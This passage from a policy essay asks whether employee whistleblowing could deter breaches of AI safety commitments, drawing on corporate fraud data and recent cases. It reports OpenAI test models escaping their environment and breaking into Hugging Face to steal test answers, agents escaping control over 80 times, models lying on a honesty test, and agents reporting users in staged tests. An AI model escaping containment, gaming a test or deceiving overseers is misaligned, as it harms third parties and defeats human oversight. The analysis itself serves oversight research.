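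None of these numbers measures deterrence. More tips could mean more fraud, or employees who are more willing to report the same amount of fraud. Penalties don't measure deterrence either. Beri and Baker mention the more than $4 billion recovered through the programme between 2010 and 2023 as part of its strong track record, but that money came from offences the programme failed to prevent.

The programme's rules do address one theoretical worry, that a large reward gives employees a reason to let an offence go ahead before reporting it. The SEC can reduce an award when a whistleblower delays unreasonably, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025. It can also increase an award for someone who first used the company's internal reporting system. But a whistleblower gets nothing if the SEC collects nothing. This happened that year to a whistleblower who had identified key witnesses and documents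 and saved investigators a lot of time.

Rewards also depend on how much the SEC enforces the law. It brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* puts the one-year fall in actions at 22 percent. Awards are capped at 30 percent, so those from that year's cases could not exceed about $330 million, even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the SEC collected every dollar. The agency says the number of cases is an incomplete measure of its effectiveness, but employees may still conclude that it is less likely to act on their reports.

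### Conditions under which reporting deterred wrongdoing

The field studies that measured behaviour, rather than reports, took place under fairly similar conditions.

| Setting | Legal penalty | Who could act | Reward for the informant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies accused by employees (Wilde) | Yes | SEC and other regulators | Usually none, as most cases preceded the SEC programme | Less misreporting for at least two years |
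| Listed companies under reward laws (Lee; Berger and Lee) | Yes | State governments, SEC | Share of the money recovered | Fraud or fraud risk down by 7 to 22% |
| Four types of Medicare fraud (Leder-Luis) | Yes | Department of Justice, or the whistleblower in court | Share of the money recovered | Nearly $19 billion saved |
| Ambulance companies, civil suits (Leder-Luis) | Yes | Department of Justice | Available through qui tam suits | No effect found |
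| Offshore banks (Johannesen and Stolper) | Yes | Tax authorities | Payment for the files | Deposits left tax havens |
| US cartels (Miller) | Yes | Department of Justice | Immunity for a member firm | Probably fewer cartels |

Every setting in the table had a legal penalty and an agency able to impose it. Most also offered a reward, but the companies Wilde studied improved without one, so a reward may not be essential once an employee has come forward. The ambulance companies show that even all three together don't guarantee better behavior.

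None of these studies examined wrongdoing that carried no legal penalty, so they can't show that a penalty is necessary. Falling share prices suggest that exposure can hurt a company before any court penalizes it. But investors may have been reacting partly to expected fines, and we don't know how they would react to a broken promise that no authority could punish.

Most AI safety commitments, including the White House Accord, are promises of that kind, so no agency can enforce them when an employee reports a breach. Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated whistleblower office for AI that has enough staff to process tips and offers rewards similar to the SEC's. If a developer has misled its investors about safety, the SEC could already reward an employee for reporting it as securities fraud. For other breaches, legislators would have to create a penalty before they could offer employees a share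 of it.

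## How broken AI commitments have come to light so far

Several AI developers have faced credible accusations of breaking their own safety commitments. Employees revealed the cases that involved budgets and internal decisions, while outsiders found missing reports and safeguards by reading what the companies published. The most serious case came to light in July 2026 because another company noticed an attack on it by OpenAI's models.

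The table lists the main cases, with the detection lag for each.

| Commitment or practice | Who exposed the problem first | Lag | Developer's reply | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of its computing power (July 2023) | Current and former staff | 6–10 months | No comment on the shortfall | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the shares of leavers who criticised it (by April 2023) | Former staff and leaked documents | At least 13 months | Apology; its chief executive said he had not known | OpenAI dropped the terms |
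| OpenAI promised to test new models under its safety framework (GPT-4o, May 2024) | Staff | About 2 months | The launch was stressful but cut no corners | Bad publicity |
| xAI promised a safety framework by February 2025 | Outsiders | None | A draft full of placeholders, then a fuller version six months late | None known |
| xAI set a limit on how often its models may lie (August 2025) | Outsiders | Short, as the score was public | The limit did not apply to a coding model | None known |
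| Google promised to evaluate much-improved models (February 2026) | Outsiders | About a week | Earlier evaluations applied, and it had done extra ones | None known |
| OpenAI promised extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk (February 2026) | Outsiders | Days | The wording was ambiguous and did not require them | No penalty announced |
| OpenAI said it kept models under close control during testing (July 2026) | Hugging Face, the company attacked | Days after the attack, months after staff warned executives | A review and a delayed release | Lawsuit by California |

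OpenAI accounts for five of the eight rows, but it may not break more promises than its rivals. About half of its safety staff left within a few months in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and former employees have less to lose by talking about a company.

### What employees exposed

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The shortfall became public in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that it had been struggling for computing power. A team member also said that OpenAI had often refused requests for a fraction of the promised amount, according to a summary by OODA Loop. Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen sources who said the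 team had never received anything close to 20 percent.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed chief executive Sam Altman. Another said it had existed since the team began. The shortage therefore took between six and ten months to come to light.

Many people must have known about the shortage, since the team still had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it. Yet the shortage apparently became public only when the team's leaders were leaving. Even then, Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares.

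It is also hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that the company never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. OpenAI could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, it could have given the team very little until 2026 and still kept its promise. That reading became hard to defend once OpenAI disbanded the team, but until then employees could not have pointed to a clear violation.

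The sources feared for their shares because OpenAI made departing staff choose between giving up shares they had already earned and signing an agreement never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. These terms made it easier to hide a promise that OpenAI had broken, though they did not themselves break a specific safety promise.

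Altman apologised within days, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the provision. Leaked documents then showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Business Insider dates one document bearing Altman's signature to 10 April 2023, so at least 13 months passed before the terms were exposed.

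OpenAI promised to remove the terms from future contracts, so this is one of the few cases in which exposure quickly fixed the problem. But the law that allowed the terms has not changed. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that AI companies can still ask staff to sign broad non-disclosure agreements, which can deter a whistleblower even when a court might refuse to enforce them. Transformer reports that in July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require permission before staff could approach regulators, which the company denied.

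The third case from 2024 concerns OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will test its models for catastrophic risks and respond to what it finds. GPT-4o, released that May, was the first big chance to apply it. The Sun Journal reported that testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, though Fortune's sources said nine days. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* says OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before testing began, and quotes one insider as saying "We basically failed at the process".

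OpenAI's spokesman admitted that the GPT-4o launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that the company cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. OpenAI did run the tests, so the dispute is about how much testing it had promised. OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and the White House said only that President Biden expected companies to keep them (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*).

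### What outsiders found in public documents

A missing report is the easiest breach to detect. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and its GPT-4.1 model in April 2025 before publishing safety reports on them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Anyone who looked for the reports on launch day could see they were missing. The brief also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing, a change nobody could have discovered by checking the company's website.

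The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for breaches by comparing what AI companies publish with what they promised. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several it found. xAI's safety framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

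Google's case required more guesswork. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the older model's evaluations still applied. It later said it had done further tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Outsiders could not confirm this, but Google's engineers would have known which model they had deployed.

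#### The first dispute under California's SB 53

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies still write their own commitments, but breaking them can now be illegal. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. It applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

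The first public accusation came within weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said reaching that level should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on the model that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

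In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but also said it had no definitive way to measure the ability. It had relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project could show that the safeguards seemed to be missing, but only those experts and the staff who ran the tests know how convincing the evidence was that the model lacked the ability.

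SB 53 may make such people more willing to talk. California's main whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation of any law, either to the government or inside their company, according to LawAI. That protection would not have helped the employees who revealed the shortage of computing power in 2024, because no law required OpenAI to keep that promise. Under SB 53, it should now cover an employee who tells the state that a large developer has violated its published framework. An employee who tells a journalist would have much less protection.

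### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, to steal the answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit against OpenAI.

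The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

Months before the attack, at least two employees had warned top executives by e-mail that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper had seen the messages, but its story appeared in late September, more than two months after the attack.

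The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI should have stopped developing the models. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "critical" level of risk until it specifies adequate safeguards. Several safety experts said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) that the models appeared to have reached that level. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models had reached the threshold on a plain reading but conceded that the wording left room for dispute. The threshold refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack qualified.

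OpenAI announced in August that it would delay releasing its Astra model while it strengthened security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has postponed a release, but they would need staff to tell them whether it has halted development, as the framework would require.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired soon after the White House signing told NPR they feared the company would walk back a recent safety commitment (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). OpenAI says it has not abandoned the commitment. If it later did, this would be a rare case of insiders warning the public before a breach.

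### When a developer rewrites its promise

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. It openly dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, so there was nothing for a whistleblower to expose. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher.

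Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had also written a separate, less detailed document to satisfy the law. Gallagher argues that this left Anthropic's detailed promises voluntary and its legally binding ones vague. A safety pact would need to prevent members from changing their obligations on their own. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to cheat could give notice that it was changing its obligations.

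Another weakness of the old policy could have made breaches hard to detect. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design it, wrote that it created "enormous" pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if a company did, the breach would be a slightly generous reading of test results. Few employees would see it, and those who did might not be sure it was a breach.

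### Scorecards of compliance

Researchers have also checked systematically whether companies keep their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was 52 percent in the first version of the study and 54 percent in the published version.

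Companies scored especially badly on their promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), averaging 17 percent. However, a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also score badly, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The scores therefore measure how much companies have shown about their compliance rather than how often they comply.

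OpenAI received the highest score, yet its employees revealed a shortage of computing power, restrictive exit agreements and rushed tests. A score based on public disclosures can't reflect problems that a company keeps to itself. It also doesn't cover promises outside the eight commitments, such as the 20 percent of computing power promised to the Superalignment team.

Scorecards are still useful because they cover every company in the same way, including those that have had no leaks. They can also show where an employee's evidence would add the most. When a company discloses nothing about a commitment, its staff can tell whether the company is keeping it, but outsiders can't.

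### What the accusations have cost

Until 2026 the consequences were almost entirely reputational. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, and several other safety researchers left too. Losing them probably hurt OpenAI, but their departures helped to expose the problem with the 20 percent promise, so they weren't a penalty for being caught.

SB 53 introduced fines, but they are capped at $1 million per violation, and OpenAI was worth about $730 billion when Gallagher wrote. If the fine were the only consequence, even certain exposure would not deter a company from a violation worth more than $1 million to it. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

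The Hugging Face attack brought a much stronger response:

- A US senator demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security.
- A coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect staff who report unlawful conduct and stop the tests until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).
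- California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).
- California sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking for civil penalties and a court order.
- Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX the same month, asking for a court order but no damages (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

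In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, relying on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. If the court agrees, a developer could face penalties for a false safety promise even where no law required it to make one. That would raise the expected penalty for breaking many commitments that now seem unenforceable. But the state acted after an attack on another company, so the case is little evidence of how the state would treat a skipped test that hurt nobody.

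The complaint also says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Investigators may need employees to tell them which other documents to ask for.

### How the cases resemble corporate fraud

As in the corporate frauds, employees often complained internally first, and some spoke publicly only after they had left. Outsiders were quickest when they could find the problem in published information, as financial analysts were with fraud. There are too few AI cases to calculate what share each group detected, and whoever compiles them has to decide what counts as a commitment.

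The AI cases in the table have also been screened less strictly than the alleged corporate frauds, because Dyck and colleagues filtered out weak lawsuits. No court has yet ruled on any of the AI cases, and in most of them the developer denies breaking its promise or says the promise did not apply, so some may not be breaches.

Nobody knows how many other breaches remain hidden. The search that followed the Hugging Face attack is a little like the search of Arthur Andersen's clients after Enron. OpenAI and others found similar attacks by OpenAI's agents, and the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. We can't use these incidents to estimate a detection probability, because losing control of an agent doesn't always break a promise and there is no comparison group. But they show that one exposure can lead investigators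 to many incidents the public had not heard about.

None of these cases involves a secret project, because no agreement yet bans the training runs that a developer might hide. The employees who came forward had seen problems that affected their daily work, and they often had colleagues who shared their concerns. These cases are therefore a poor guide to whether a small group chosen for its loyalty would expose a secret project.

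## Whether insider detection makes breaking an AI safety pact unprofitable

At the rates measured for corporate fraud, the risk of exposure by an employee would not deter a developer from a breach that pays off within six months. Employees would expose about 0.9 percent of such breaches before then, so the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the prize to deter one. All detectors together would expose about 8 percent, and the penalty would still have to be 11 times the prize.

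A lead in AI lasts roughly six months. Anthropic released its flagship model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the next version, Fable 5.2, five months later. If rivals work at a similar pace, a developer that gets ahead by cheating has about that long before they catch up. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if only the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

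### The calculation

Employees expose about 4 percent of frauds, and the median fraud they expose has lasted 1.4 years. If each fraud they will eventually expose has the same chance of coming out in every month it stays hidden, then half of those still hidden come out every 1.4 years, and the share exposed within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/1.4). That share is 22 percent at six months, so employees expose about 0.9 percent of all frauds within six months.

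A developer that loses its prize *G* and pays a penalty *F* if exposed in time will comply when the chance of timely exposure, *P*, is at least *G*/(*G* + *F*). The penalty, as a multiple of the prize, must therefore be at least

*F*/*G* = (1 − *P*)/*P*

For employees alone, the multiple is 113. For all detectors, with 33 percent of frauds exposed and a median of 1.2 years, *P* is 8.3 percent and the multiple is 11.

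| Assumption | Employees: exposed in time | Penalty needed | All detectors: exposed in time | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach pays off in 3 months | 0.5% | 214 × prize | 4% | 22 × prize |
| 6 months | 0.9% | 113 × | 8% | 11 × |
| 1 year | 1.6% | 63 × | 14% | 6 × |
| 3 years | 3.1% | 31 × | 27% | 2.7 × |
| 6 months, low estimates (3% and 24% ever exposed) | 0.7% | 151 × | 6% | 16 × |
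| 6 months, high estimates (8% and 45% ever exposed) | 1.8% | 56 × | 11% | 8 × |

The estimate for employees depends more on the assumption of a constant hazard than on the exact percentage. If the hazard started at zero and rose steadily as a fraud aged, while the median stayed the same, employees would expose only 0.3 percent of frauds within six months, and the penalty would have to be almost 300 times the prize. A rising hazard is plausible because employees need time to notice a problem, complain internally and give up on their managers.

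If the penalty must be 113 times the gain to deter a breach, even the threat of losing its entire early-2026 value of about $730 billion would deter OpenAI only from breaches worth less than about $6.5 billion. Counting all detectors would raise that limit to about $66 billion. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The collapse of the pact could serve as the penalty instead. In the earlier repeated game, a developer gains 2 by cheating once and loses 2 in every later period if the pact collapses, so the chance of detection per period must be at least (1 − *δ*)/*δ* to deter cheating. If each period lasts six months, an 8.3 percent chance is enough when *δ* is at least 0.92, which requires developers to be patient and expect the pact to matter for years. If they see a one in six chance every six months that somebody wins the race, the required detection probability rises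 to 20 percent, even if they are otherwise perfectly patient.

### Break-even detection for each type of breach

The three types of breach need different profitability calculations. A developer that skips a safety test keeps the gain even if somebody exposes it later, so the calculation depends on the chance that the breach is ever exposed. A developer that underfunds its safety team saves money each month and risks exposure each month. A hidden training run has to stay hidden until the developer has benefited from it.

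The table shows the detection needed to break even for penalties of different sizes. For underfunding, the gain is one year's savings.

| Breach | Penalty equal to the gain | 3 × the gain | 10 × the gain | Measured, all detectors | Measured, employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test: chance of ever being exposed | 100% | 33% | 10% | 33% | 4% |
| Underfunded safety team: chance per month | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
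| Hidden training run: chance within six months | 50% | 25% | 9% | 8% | 0.9% |

With a penalty of ten times the gain, all detectors together would deter skipped tests and underfunding, and come close to deterring hidden training runs. With a penalty of three times the gain, they would just about deter skipped tests, but only if the one-third estimate is right, and it is probably too high. Employees alone would not deter any of these breaches at any penalty in the table.

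These comparisons use fraud rates for AI breaches, and there are reasons to expect both higher and lower rates in AI.

### Reasons to expect more detection in AI

Many AI researchers fear what they are building. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who published at top AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. An accountant who discovers false sales figures has no comparable reason to act. In the model of an employee's decision, this fear raises *M*, the value of stopping the breach.

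But people who fear AI do not always try to stop their own company. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk calls AI a fundamental risk to civilization and has suggested he joined the race because the race would happen without him. An employee who thinks the same way may believe exposing their employer would only help a less careful rival. The OpenAI staff who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack were evidently worried, but the public learned of their warnings only afterward.

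Large AI projects also involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models. The table gives these counts and the chance of a leak within six months at Grimes's highest leak rate, which came from the FBI scandal. It also shows how likely each contributor would have to be to expose a breach for there to be a 25 percent chance that at least one did, if they all decided independently.

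| Model | Contributors | Chance of a leak in six months at the FBI rate | Chance needed per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 3.5% | 0.10% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 6% | 0.05% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 14% | 0.02% |

The last column is encouraging, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a breach seems low for someone who fears the technology. The lists also leave out many potential witnesses, such as data centre staff and suppliers. But people on the same project do not decide independently whether to report, and many contributors to a model would know nothing about a particular breach.

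The number of outsiders who could notice a hidden project depends on where it runs. According to Baker and colleagues, a secret data centre would involve builders, maintenance staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance, procurement and law, while secret use of a known data centre would involve far fewer people, mainly the researchers, the officials who ordered it and the staff who manage the computers. A leading developer would probably choose the second option. A run just above the draft treaty's limit needs about a thousand H100 chips for a month, and would be easy to overlook in a company that uses many times that number.

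Finally, AI is a close-knit profession. Beri and Baker quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on the San Francisco rumour mill, in which a small circle of people work on AI by day and socialise together at weekends. Rumours could reach a rival in the pact much faster than evidence reaches a court, and the rival might act on weaker evidence. That makes both timely detection and false alarms more likely, and false alarms weaken a pact. A small profession also punishes people who speak out against it. Social pressure discouraged at least 47 percent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, though all of them reported anyway.

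### Reasons to expect less

A developer can limit how many people understand what it is doing. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and about 80 percent of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. People who see only part of the wrongdoing rarely seem to become successful whistleblowers. An engineer who optimises code for a training run without knowing the run's total size may not realise that it exceeds a limit.

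AI staff also have more to lose than most employees. Beri and Baker mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Few people receive such offers, but even losing the $3 million in shares from the earlier example could outweigh a large reward, given the chance that nobody acts on the report.

Many AI breaches are also open to dispute, and access to confidential data may not settle the matter. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less certain private version of the company's report, which gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from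 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a pact imposed duties at such a threshold, an employee with all the data could still be unsure whether the company had broken it.

Automation could reduce the number of witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. The estimate is uncertain, and a company can make faster progress without employing fewer people. But a developer whose AI agents write the code and run the experiments could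 carry out a hidden project with a handful of staff. If 20 people knew about the project, each would need a 1.4 percent chance of exposing it within six months for the overall chance of exposure to reach 25 percent. That is about 14 times the chance each of GPT-4's contributors would need. Even if AI replaces the engineers, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, including executives, data centre workers and staff who oversee the AI systems.

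Employees are probably more likely to expose a skipped test or an underfunded team at an AI company than a typical fraud, because many worried people can see the problem. They are probably less likely to expose a small hidden project, and the chance that they do so within six months may be below even 0.9 percent. These are judgements, since nobody has measured detection rates for AI breaches.

### AI agents as witnesses

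AI systems that replace human employees could also take over their role as witnesses to misconduct. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that companies train the AI systems they use internally to report misconduct they come across while doing other work. In its main example, an agent improving a company's training code finds that its user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and switched off the security alerts. The agent reports this through an internal channel without telling the user.

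AI agents have occasionally blown the whistle in tests. The essay quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model doing so in scenarios where it worked for an organisation that was deliberately concealing serious harm. So an agent can recognise misconduct and act on it without special training, but Anthropic calls the behaviour unintended and advises against giving the model powerful tools where it might see evidence of grave wrongdoing. These staged scenarios also don't show how often agents would report a real breach.

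False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month and wrongly report misconduct in one out of 10,000. That makes 100 false reports a month, which could easily cause people to miss one true report. The essay suggests that agents investigate before they report. An agent that notices missing safety tests, for example, should check whether engineers approved the change and replaced the tests with better ones.

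Having many agents also would not provide the protection that having many people might. Copies of one model have the same training, so if one copy ignores a certain kind of breach, the others probably will too. The formula for independent witnesses, 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, would therefore be badly wrong for them.

The biggest obstacle is that the developer controls the agents, so it can train them to stay silent and can read or block their reports. An internal reporting channel helps against a rogue employee, but not against a breach the chief executive has approved. The essay acknowledges that companies have little incentive to adopt the idea and suggests that regulation may be necessary. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it would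 know about the violation and could report it themselves.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think making current systems do this is probably feasible with a few years of work, but that it could be extremely difficult for future systems because it would require solving much of the general problem of making AI do what people intend.

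### How a verification programme could use insiders

Most of the measured rates are for employees who had to find someone to tell and take the risk alone. Baker and colleagues describe a programme that would instead put employees in regular contact with a verifier, such as an inspectorate run by the other parties.

1. The developer regularly sends relevant staff to a building that the verifier has secured. Everyone's visit lasts equally long, so the developer cannot tell who reported something.
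2. Each employee privately checks the developer's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer. An engineer might discover that the declared size of a training run is wrong, even if they had never suspected a violation.
3. The verifier takes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the declarations, to confirm that the developer has made the same claims elsewhere. The hash does not reveal what the declarations say.
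4. Employees may disclose only agreed kinds of information, so that the visits do not become a way to steal trade secrets.
5. The verifier uses public records and questions about the work to check that the developer has sent the right people. A developer that sends impostors creates more people who could expose it.

This design would address several of the problems described earlier by hiding who reported, giving employees who see only part of a project something to compare their knowledge with, and guaranteeing that somebody outside the company will listen. It could also shorten the detection lag, because employees would not have to decide when to come forward.

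Suppose 20 people know about a hidden project, and each makes a visit every three months, with a 2 percent chance of revealing the project each time. Over six months they make 40 visits, and if the chances are independent, the project has a 55 percent chance of coming to light. But if only one project in ten has disloyal staff and the other nine have none, the chance that a given project comes to light can't exceed 10 percent, however many visits people make. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether their measures would overcome a determined effort to divide up the work and select loyal staff.

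The verifier could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their stories. This could work even if nobody wants to report, provided that some staff lie badly. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, because both have strong precedents and can check many kinds of claim. The corporate evidence supports the more cautious view. The 7 to 22 percent reductions in wrongdoing found under whistleblower reward laws would leave most breaches in place. But the programmes under those laws did not include compulsory visits, so a programme like the one Baker and colleagues describe might do better.

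In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors and chip tracking would control training runs, while insiders would mainly help enforce the limits on research. The insiders' task is harder because a small group can develop an idea, and its members may disagree about whether it counts as prohibited research.

Rewards could encourage employees to report violations. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a larger share of the penalty than the SEC pays, because they risk lucrative careers. The reward must still be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise, a company could agree with an employee to break the rules and pay the penalty, and the two could split the profit after the employee collected the larger reward. Beri and Baker also propose an advice service to help employees judge whether they have good reason to suspect a violation, which would be especially useful when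 a breach is open to dispute.

### Embedded assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators are not employees, so their findings would not count as insider detection, but they can see some of the evidence that employees see, and employees can talk to them.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff a workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, so they lack one of employees' main reasons to stay quiet.

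METR used this access in October to review Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but after seeing examples withheld from the public, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews for its study of how much AI was speeding up research.

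According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so the public could not see it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. In a pact, those developers would need reassurance, but they would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

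Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties might make assessors more lenient, but they might also lead employees to trust assessors with their concerns.

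OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. A developer planning a breach could wait for such a pilot to end or choose an activity outside its scope.

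The rules for talking to employees make the programme a poor channel for whistleblowers. When approached by an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

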